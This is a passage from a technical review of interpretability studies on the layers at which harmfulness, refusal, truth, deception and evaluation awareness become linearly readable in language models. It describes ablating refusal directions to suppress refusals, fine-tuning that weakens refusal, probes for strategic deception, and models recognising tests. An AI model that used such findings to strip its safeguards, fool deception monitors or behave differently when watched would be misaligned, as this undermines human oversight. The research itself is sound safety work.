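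Patching can make a concept seem to become available earlier than it does. If one replaces the embeddings of "Colosseum" with those of "Louvre", the model will output "Paris", because this amounts to changing the prompt. Later layers can use the information in these embeddings to retrieve the concept of Paris even if the embeddings don't contain the concept itself.

Patching can also make a concept seem to appear later than it does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a model not to use a certain word, then replaced the state at one position with the state from a run without that instruction. This had no effect at layers 0–17, because later layers could still read the instruction at other positions. Patching several positions or layers together can reveal information held in more than one place. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched one layer at a time and found no single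 layer responsible for the right answer. The paper acknowledges that the processing could be spread over many layers, or that the method could have missed a specific place where it happens.

### Self-repair

The suppressing heads in GPT-2 small are one case of self-repair, in which later components make up for part of what an ablation removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed it in *The Hydra Effect* after ablating whole attention layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it for single heads, as the difference between how much a head adds to the correct token's logit and how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, because removing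 a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the rest isn't a response to damage. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal from one or two important neurons. Its strength $\lambda$ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the difference between true and false is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line,

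$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is −2. The component contributes −1 in a normal run and +1 when the signal is removed. Its contribution rises because it is no longer opposing the signal, though it can look as if it is compensating for the loss. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The test covered only components selected for writing words for truth or falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

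Removing a concept at a single layer can make it seem to start mattering later than it does, because the layers that follow can restore the signal or stop counteracting it, and fewer layers remain to do so after a late removal than after an early one. Removing the concept from several layers together is a stronger test. In Foo and Lee (2026), *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, this had a large effect, while removal at one early layer had almost none.

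### What a claim about onset should report

Anyone who claims that concept C appears at layer L should state the rule for the onset, the layers tested and how they are numbered, the token position, the kind of probe and the number of examples. The claim also needs a score on texts unlike the training texts, the scores of a word-only classifier and of shuffled labels, and a range for L. For the French example, a complete claim might read:

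We fitted a new linear probe at each of the seven layers, using the last token of 2,000 sentences and counting the first layer after the embeddings as layer 1. Layer 4 was the first where AUROC on topics absent from training passed the halfway point between chance and its peak. When we resampled the sentences, this layer ranged from 3 to 4. A word-only classifier scored 0.70, and no layer exceeded 0.53 with shuffled labels.

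This would support the claim that the concept is readable by layer 4. To claim that the model uses the concept from layer 4, the researchers would also have to change the signal there and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. If removing the signal at layer 4 had no effect, they would also need to remove it from the later layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

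## At what depth do harmfulness and refusal become readable?

To refuse a harmful request, a chat model has to recognise the harm and then begin an answer that declines the request. Well-trained models nearly always do both or neither, so the two are hard to tell apart in the model's activations. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones. A linear probe that detected only the coming refusal would still sort 98% of the requests correctly into harmful and harmless. To separate the two, researchers need exceptions, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

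### The refusal direction

In the best-known study of refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, but did not try to separate harmfulness from refusal. A chat model receives each request in a template that adds a few fixed tokens after it to mark where the request ends and the answer begins. At each of these tokens and at each layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They tested the resulting directions on other requests and, among those that changed little else, kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. In every model, ablating that direction made the model refuse harmful requests much less often, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request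 for the health benefits of yoga.

The selected directions came from relative depths between 0.26 and 0.78, with a median of 0.56. Model size doesn't explain the spread. In the Llama-2 family, the depth was 0.44 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.65 for the 13-billion one and 0.26 for the 70-billion one. These figures show which layer supplied the most effective direction, and refusal may have been readable well before that layer. The researchers excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only promote the opening words of a refusal, so they could not have selected a depth above 0.8.

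The name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect on the output. The researchers built it by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, and they dropped validation requests on which a model did not react as expected. The direction could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

Refusal may also have more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, though the safety-related ones were closer to one another than to the rest. Steering with any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals, including unwanted ones. The researchers attribute this to a core of SAE features shared by all kinds of refusal, while other features affect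 the style of each kind.

### Two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the exceptions to pull the two concepts apart. They read the stream at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. The model has read the whole request by the first of these positions, so a difference between them must come from further processing and not from new information about the request. At each position, the researchers located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to:

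| Exception | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

At the end of the request, hidden states group by harmfulness, while at the end of the template they group by whether the model is about to refuse. The directions for harmfulness and refusal are also very different. In Llama 2, the cosine between them is only around 0.1.

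Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a request about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

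A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objected that "No" is an ordinary answer to this question, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction might act shallowly, by promoting words with a negative or declining sense, and that it would be interesting to find out whether models represent declining to answer as a separate concept. The objection doesn't affect the harmfulness result, because the harmfulness direction pushed the model towards "Certainly", a word that no refusal would begin with.

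Reading harmfulness at the end of the request has a drawback, because requests end with different tokens while the template always ends with the same one. If most of the harmless requests in a dataset end with a question mark and most of the harmful ones don't, a harm direction from this position may partly encode punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked for this in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the last token explained the requests' readings along the harm direction.

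### Readable before it matters

Foo and Lee measured readability and influence at the same layers in five language models that accept speech. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni, has 28 layers in its language part. They paired each of 588 spoken harmful requests with a harmless one on the same subject, for instance a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. At layers 8, 14, 16 and 20, they projected the state at the end of the prompt onto each layer's harmful-minus-harmless direction. This separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.997 at all four layers.

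To measure influence, they used the logits $z_t$ for the first token of the answer:

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}.$$

$R$ contains tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $C$ contains those that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A positive $G$ means the model leans towards refusing, and $G$ averaged 6.85 on harmful requests. The researchers ablated the direction at one layer at a time and recorded the change in $G$ on categories of harm they had not used to find the direction.

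| Layers ablated | Relative depth | Change in $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| 14 | 0.50 | −2.51 |
| 16 | 0.57 | −7.10 |
| 17 | 0.61 | −9.19 |
| 20 | 0.71 | −5.43 |
| 8 to 15 together | 0.29–0.54 | −6.01 |

Ablating random directions changed $G$ by at most 0.02. The contrast is almost perfectly readable at layer 8, but ablating it there has about one-seventieth of the effect it has at layer 16.

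Ablating the directions at layers 8 to 15 together had 85% of the effect of ablating layer 16 alone. Self-repair could explain why layer 8 seems unimportant by itself. But as Foo and Lee point out, the group includes layer 15, which has one of the largest effects on its own and may account for most of the total. Ablating only layers 8 to 12 would be a cleaner test of whether the early signal matters.

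The prompts are a bigger problem because Foo and Lee generated the harmless requests from templates, while the harmful ones had natural wording. Their directions may therefore partly separate templated sentences from natural ones. When they found new directions using naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, which was still about 60 times the new directions' effect at layer 8 (−0.03). The templates probably also raised the AUROC. Foo and Lee computed it on the same categories of harm they had used to find the directions, which makes it an easier test than the ablations. They describe the directions as "refusal-linked" and do not claim that these represent harmfulness alone.

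In the other four models, the largest effects were at relative depths of 0.60 to 0.71. The signal seems to come from the text model underlying each speech model. During spoken requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating a direction computed from written requests had 99% of the effect of ablating the one computed from spoken requests, even though the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.76. However, $G$ covers only the first token, and similar changes in it had very different consequences. In Qwen2.5-Omni, three quarters of refusals became harmful answers, while in another model, DeSTA2.5, none did.

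### A harm signal that languages share

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) asked why a model that refuses a request in English may comply with the same request in another language. They studied Sarvam-30B in English and five Indian languages. The model reasons in writing before it answers and has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18.

Harmfulness becomes linearly readable in the middle layers, where the input language is harder to identify. A linear probe identified the language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18; chance accuracy was 17%. The harm direction is nearly the same in every language. At layer 11, the directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English one. The model therefore seems to detect harm in non-English requests, although the signal is weaker. Before normalisation,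 the English direction had a length of 37.4, and the others were between 22 and 25.

For refusal, the researchers compared states from a later point, where the model outputs its verdict. They subtracted the average state for answers that complied from the average for answers that refused. The difference had a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, so it was largest at the end of the stack. It was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

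Part of the late growth may have nothing to do with refusal, because residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth and this model's are unusually long at layer 18. Some of the angle between the harm and refusal directions could also reflect a difference in position rather than in concept, since the harm direction comes from the prompt and the refusal direction from the output.

Kompella and Mahajan call the harm signal weak, which seems to contradict Foo and Lee's near-perfect AUROC of 0.997. Kompella and Mahajan measured the signal with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, and found that $d$ peaked at 0.95 at layer 9. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a $d$ of 0.95 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, and an AUROC of 0.997 corresponds to a $d$ of about 3.9.

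But the two studies compared different groups. Foo and Lee compared harmful with harmless requests. Kompella and Mahajan compared answers that refused with answers that complied, and a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. Suppose a model recognises harm perfectly, refuses only harmful requests, and complies with a mixture that is half harmful and half harmless. Each refused request then scores higher on harm than the harmless requests the model complied with, and ties with the harmful ones. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With this mixture, a perfect harm signal would look exactly as weak as the one in Sarvam-30B, though the real mixture may be different. The low $d$ shows that harm readings predict poorly whether this model refuses, but it is little evidence of how well the model recognises harm.

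The harm direction can still influence refusal. Adding it to the stream at every step of generation made the model refuse harmful requests that it had previously answered. The model refused 87% of these requests when the direction was added at layer 5, 93% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The signal apparently has to arrive before about layer 11 for the rest of the network to use it.

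Adding the direction at layer 10 in a single forward pass did much less. Measured with the logit lens, the log-probability of refusal words rose by 1.7 at layer 10 and 0.6 at layer 14, and the gain was gone by the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model builds up a refusal over many generated tokens. That is plausible for a model that reasons before answering, but the single-pass test is hard to pass. Without the intervention, refusal words had a log-probability of about −38 at the output, probably because the model was about to reason rather than answer.

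In the last layer, the MLP experts (parallel MLPs, of which each token uses a few) and attention have large, opposing effects on refusal. By the researchers' gradient-based estimate, the experts contribute 9.5 towards refusing and attention contributes 8.9 against. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model, also has a late MLP layer that promotes refusal and an attention layer that opposes it about equally. Refusal might differ between languages because different experts are involved. In Sarvam-30B, the experts whose use is most closely linked to harm overlap considerably between English and the other languages at layer 11, but hardly at all at layer 18.

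*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds a similar split, with attention recognising harm and MLPs writing refusal, mainly in late layers and at the start of the answer. Training a model to be a safe assistant strengthened the MLPs' writing but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read. If this is right, models learn to recognise harm mostly from ordinary text, and safety training teaches them how to respond to it.

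### Harm without refusal in looped models

Some models apply the same layers several times, and one can stop them early without changing any weights. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied the Ouro models, which normally run their whole stack four times. After each loop, they trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests, and computed a refusal direction to compare with the one after the fourth loop. They measured behaviour with the refusal gap, which is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

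| Model | Harm probe AUROC, one loop and four | Cosine between one-loop and final refusal directions | Refusal gap, one loop and four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960, 0.982 | 0.412 | 0.264, 0.737 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967, 0.986 | 0.486 | 0.133, 0.827 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982, 0.989 | 0.842 | 0.463, 0.834 |

After one loop, harmfulness is almost as readable as it will ever be, but the models' refusals distinguish much less between harmful and harmless requests. Azizi and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction has not yet settled. When they scored one-loop states along the final direction instead of with a new probe, the AUROC fell to 0.880, 0.887 and 0.966, so some of the information lies outside the direction that the final layers read.

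They add that models whose direction settles earlier lose less of their refusal behaviour. The 2.6-billion-parameter model fits this pattern, but the two smaller ones don't. Ouro-1.4B has the lower cosine of the two but keeps 36% of its refusal gap after one loop, compared with 16% for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Adding the final direction after one loop clearly widened the gap in only one of the three models. In the other two, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose by similar amounts. An unsettled direction probably explains part of the loss, but something else must contribute too.

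Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained two copies of Ouro-1.4B to refuse, one using only the state after the last loop and the other using the state after a randomly chosen loop. After a single loop, the refusal gap was 0.118 in the first copy and 0.399 in the second. The usual link between harm and refusal thus seems to form mainly at the depth used in refusal training.

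These results reveal little about the depth at which harmfulness first becomes readable in an ordinary model. Every layer of an Ouro model has run once by the end of the first loop, so harmfulness could have become readable at any layer. Removing layers from an ordinary model also has a different effect from running fewer loops in an Ouro model. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its accuracy on maths problems.

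### Fine-tuning changes one position and spares the other

Further training on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models stop recognising harm or still recognise it but refuse less. They trained a harm probe for each layer of eight chat models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of the models. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

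Using the old probes was deliberate. A new probe would show that harm is readable somehow, whereas an old one tests whether the original direction still works. To compare separations, the researchers divided the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests by the scores' pooled standard deviation, before and after fine-tuning:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}.$$

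AUROC alone would not show most of the change. If two groups start eight standard deviations apart and retention is 0.38, they end up about three apart, but the AUROC is still 0.98.

At the last token of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, median retention was 0.87 in versions whose refusal had not weakened and 0.38 in those whose refusal had. Retention there was lower in versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). The two groups began to diverge at relative depths between 0.30 and 0.69, depending on the model, and retention was lowest in the last third of the layers.

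The same pattern appears in individual requests. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the harmful requests that weakened models answered had a median of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the end of the request, the ones they answered were still at 0.95. A lower score at the template tends to go with an answer, but not always. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, a request about culturing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model still declined it.

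Part of the change at the template is drift. A newly trained linear probe had a retention of 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the old one, so some of the information had moved to other directions. Part of the change is also unrelated to safety, since a probe for request length separated long requests from short ones less well at the template too. Its retention was 0.58 in the weakened versions and 0.72 in the others. But the length probe tracked refusal far less closely than the harm probe did. The researchers make no causal claim, so the change at the template could cause the weaker refusals or only accompany them.

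Tests on other data show that the near-perfect readings depend partly on the datasets. When Cao and colleagues used requests from sources that the probes had not seen, even the original models' AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96, and to between 0.67 and 0.93 when the harmless requests sounded harmful. The two positions also made different mistakes on these requests:

| Share that the original models' probes flag as harmful | Request's last token | Template's last token |
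|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from new sources | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 1–6% | 47–83% |

The template probe tends to classify harmless requests that sound dangerous as harmful, much as the models tend to refuse them. The request probe seldom makes that mistake, but it misses 49–73% of the new harmful requests. These results support Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the positions. They also show that a probe with an AUROC above 0.99 on its own data may have learned a rather narrow version of harmfulness.

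### Comparing depths and positions

| Source and measurement | Token position | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues: most effective refusal direction | Template | 0.26–0.78 |
| Foo and Lee: harmful requests readable | End of the prompt | 0.29, the first layer tested, and later |
| Foo and Lee: ablation has the most effect, main model | All positions | 0.61 |
| Kompella and Mahajan: harm reading best separates refusals from compliance | Verdict in the output | 0.47 |
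| Kompella and Mahajan: change that accompanies refusal is largest | Verdict in the output | 0.95 |
| Azizi and colleagues: harmful requests readable | Prompt | After one of four loops |
| Cao and colleagues: harm readings survive fine-tuning | Request's last token | Every layer |
| Cao and colleagues: weakened and unweakened versions diverge | Template's last token | 0.30–0.69 |

None of these results shows where harmfulness first becomes readable. Foo and Lee found it at the first layer they tested, so it could have become readable much earlier. Making it readable may not take much computation, because classifiers given only the words of a text already detect toxic content and jailbreaks well. In at least one model, harmful requests are readable by a relative depth of about 0.3, though the wording of the prompts made the task easier.

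The depths for refusal vary more, partly because the methods measure different things. Ablation finds layers where the rest of the network still relies on a signal, mostly around the middle or somewhat later. The size of the change in the residual stream shows which layers write the most to it, and these can be at the very end. Both results could hold in a single model if a signal at 0.6 of its depth caused layers at 0.9 to write the words of a refusal.

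Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B factual questions and trained probes to predict whether it would decline to answer or give a wrong answer. Accuracy rose all the way to the deepest layer, where the AUROC was 0.944. These refusals concern a lack of knowledge rather than harm, so they may form at a different depth from the refusals in the other studies.

A harm reading that rises steadily with depth can also be misleading. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad projected the last token's state onto a separate harm direction at each layer. The reading rose steadily with depth for harmful prompts but stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones. Mohammad interprets the rise as the model gradually inferring the intent behind a prompt. But the norm of the residual stream also grows with depth, so a harm signal that kept a constant share of it would produce a rising reading even if the model had inferred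 the intent in its early layers. Dividing each reading by the spread of readings at the same layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

Whether a model refuses or complies can still change several layers after harmfulness becomes clearly readable. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip layers to save computation, found that a probe at layer 16 detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.946. For seven combinations of prompt and later layer, running or skipping that one layer determined whether the model refused or complied. In two examples, at layers 20 and 21, the layer 16 probe had already strongly identified the prompt as harmful. These seven cases don't show how often this happens.

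## At what depth do truth, deception and awareness of being tested become readable?

A harmful request usually looks harmful on the page, but a lie often doesn't look like a lie. Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes and why it answers as it does. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| Case | Model believes | Model says | False? | Contradicts belief? | Meant to mislead? |
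|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No | No |
| Obeys an instruction to answer wrongly | Canberra | Sydney | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleads the user to reach a goal | Canberra | Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to mislead but is mistaken | Sydney | Canberra | No | Yes | Yes |

A linear probe that separates the third case from honest, correct answers could be detecting the property in any of the last three columns. We can tell which one only by testing the probe on the other cases.

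*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) restricts truth to plain factual statements. It distinguishes truth from compliance, as when a model told to answer incorrectly writes that Paris is in Egypt, and from deception. Belief is harder to establish, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, treats a model as believing something if it answers several related questions consistently, which larger models do more often.

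### The truth of a statement

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained classifiers on 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. Their classifiers were small neural networks, not linear probes, and they tested each one on a topic absent from its training. They compared five layers in the second half of two 32-layer models:

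| Layer | Relative depth | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | OPT-6.7b, accuracy | OPT-6.7b on its own sentences, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 83.0% | 65.2% | 0.661 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 0.718 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 76.2% | 68.9% | 0.744 |
| 28 | 0.88 | 73.2% | 65.1% | 0.761 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 71.1% | 64.5% | 0.759 |

In Llama, the earliest layer Azaria and Mitchell tested was the best, so the real peak may be in the first half of the model. In OPT, the best layer moved from 20 to 28 when they tested the classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT had written. They had no good explanation for this. But they had trained those classifiers on the original sentences, so the last column shows which layer's classifier transfers best to a new kind of sentence, which may not be the layer where truth is easiest to read.

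The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when given sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, so simple cues in the wording can't explain much of the result. According to Marks and Tegmark, later work found another weakness in the original classifiers, which failed on statements containing "not".

Marks and Tegmark began with activation patching. They gave Llama 2 models the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true, then copied in internal states from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". States in three places affected the answer: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and where the model was about to answer. The states at the end of the statement probably hold its truth value, because the model has read the whole statement by then but has not begun to answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers,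 they took the state at the full stop from layer 15, the deepest layer at which the end-of-statement states affected the answer.

Plots of the model's internal states showed true and false statements mixed together in the early layers. They separated rapidly in the early middle layers, though statements that joined two claims with "and" or "or" separated later.

The direction from false to true statements also changed with depth. In early layers, it was opposite for statements like "Paris is in France" and statements like "Paris is not in Japan". The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and then aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent whether two things are closely associated, as Paris and France are, and that later layers represent truth. A close association tends to make a plain statement true and a negated one false.

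No direction has to turn for this to happen. Suppose association and truth have fixed, perpendicular directions, and that the gap between true and false statements has length $a$ along the first and $t$ along the second. The difference between true and false is then $(a, t)$ for plain statements and $(-a, t)$ for negated ones, and the cosine between the two is

$$\frac{t^2 - a^2}{t^2 + a^2}.$$

With $a$ fixed at 1, the cosine is −1 when $t$ is 0, 0 when $t$ is 1, and 0.8 when $t$ is 3. A growing truth signal alone would therefore produce all three stages. Anyone who tested only plain statements could place the onset of truth too early, because a probe could sort those statements perfectly at a layer where $t$ is still 0. A better choice for the onset is the first layer where one probe works on both kinds of statement.

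Changing the truth signal changes the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark shifted the states of false statements along a probe's direction and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treats them as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one direction was the average state of true statements minus that of false ones, computed over plain and negated statements, and it scored 0.85. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe, scored 0.33, although the two methods classified statements about equally well. A direction built from likely and unlikely text with no factual content also scored 0.70, so a high score doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. The statements tested were all simple and uncontroversial, and the results can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

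### Lies on instruction

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six Qwen and DeepSeek models write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token's activations to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the model, then declined slightly.

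Accuracy also depended on the model. The probes did little better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% in the larger Qwen models and more than 90% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained for reasoning. Larger models may represent deception more clearly, or they may just be better at writing deceptive arguments when instructed to. An evaluator judged 79.2% of the largest model's supposedly deceptive arguments to be deceptive, but only 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that ignored the instructions, which should reduce the effect of this difference.

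To count the directions that carry the information, the researchers trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the largest Qwen model and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

The number of directions removed, up to 100, depends heavily on the method, so it doesn't show that these models represent deception in that many ways. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if two groups have the same average activation, no linear predictor fitted to them improves on a constant guess. Removing the difference between the averages makes them equal, so one removal would be enough on the data used to compute it. Logistic regression usually finds a different direction. If each new direction had a cosine of 0.2 with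 what remained of the difference, each removal would take away 4% of its squared length, and a tenth would still be left after 56 rounds. The long series of removals is therefore compatible with a single direction that the probes remove only gradually.

Boxo and colleagues doubt that their data capture true deception, because the prompts tell the models to give wrong arguments and the models may lack consistent intentions. Their setup matches the second case in the Australian example. A probe could also succeed by detecting weak arguments, whatever the model believed about them.

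### Strategic deception and other kinds of lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to reach a goal without being told to lie. One of their probes reads the model's state after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive, with the answer "No" already filled in. They reported that this probe separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly.

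Even a very accurate detector can raise many false alarms if lies are rare. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses gives about ten false alarms for every lie it catches. The number grows if honest responses in real use resemble lies more than the control responses did. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that researchers often validate such detectors on datasets closely related to the training data. It also describes averaging a probe's scores over layers, which is convenient for detection but hides any effect of depth.

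Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested transfer directly. They trained probes on examples of lies and tested them on four different kinds, at relative depths of 0.20 and 0.66 in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. For comparison, they also trained a new probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

| Kind of lie | Transferred probe, 0.20 | Transferred probe, 0.66 | New probe, 0.20 | New probe, 0.66 |
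|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hides that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that deeper layers work better for the first two kinds of lie and earlier layers for the last two. They suggest that deep layers may lose the surface features that probes rely on in harmful contexts.

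The figures don't support the second half of that conclusion. An AUROC of 0.31 means the probe tends to rank lies below honest answers, and reversing its scores would give 0.69, slightly better than the 0.64 at the earlier layer. The new probe also improved with depth on the same lies. So the deeper layer still separates these lies from honest answers, but the transferred probe tends to rank them in the wrong order.

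Denials of hazardous knowledge are the clearest case, because the transferred probe classifies them backwards at both depths. Moustafa and colleagues think that the model represents such a denial in the reverse of the way it represents an ordinary fabrication. Perhaps the probe learned to detect something like misbehaviour. In most training examples the lie is the bad response, but someone worried about misuse might prefer that a model deny knowing how to do something dangerous.

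The new probes read the state after the follow-up question, while the transferred logistic probes average over the response, so the two are not strictly comparable. A new probe could also do well on the last kind of lie by detecting denials in general.

The kind of lie used for training also mattered. Moustafa and colleagues compared probes trained with added examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or all three. For false claims about the model itself, exaggerations worked best at a depth of 0.20 and fabrications at 0.66. For denials of hazardous knowledge, omissions worked best at both depths. Adding all three was never best for any kind of lie. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-27B, SAE features worked about as well as ordinary activations, so breaking the activations into features didn't isolate a general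 signal for lying.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually look for it by contrasting test prompts with ordinary requests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained one probe per layer on each of six datasets, covering all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each dataset, the researchers kept the probe with the highest AUROC on a separate set of questions about testing and deployment.

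Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied a similar method to 11 models:

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
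| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

In the Qwen and Gemma families, the best layer is late in most of the smaller models and early in the largest. Manek suggests this may be because large models represent the difference between testing and deployment more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is accessible from early layers.

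The Qwen results are hard to reconcile with this. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so its best layer is the first. Manek reads the stream before each layer's attention, so at the first layer it contains only token embeddings. Manek built each direction at the token for an answer such as A or B, so the first layer's direction reflects only the embeddings of those answers. The reading for a test question averages over all its tokens, so at this layer it depends only on which tokens the question contains. The AUROC of 0.754 therefore came from vocabulary alone. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the best reading comes after a single layer.

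The best layer is also unstable. With 200 test questions of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02. If a model's AUROC is nearly the same at every layer, a difference that small could move its best layer from one end of the model to the other.

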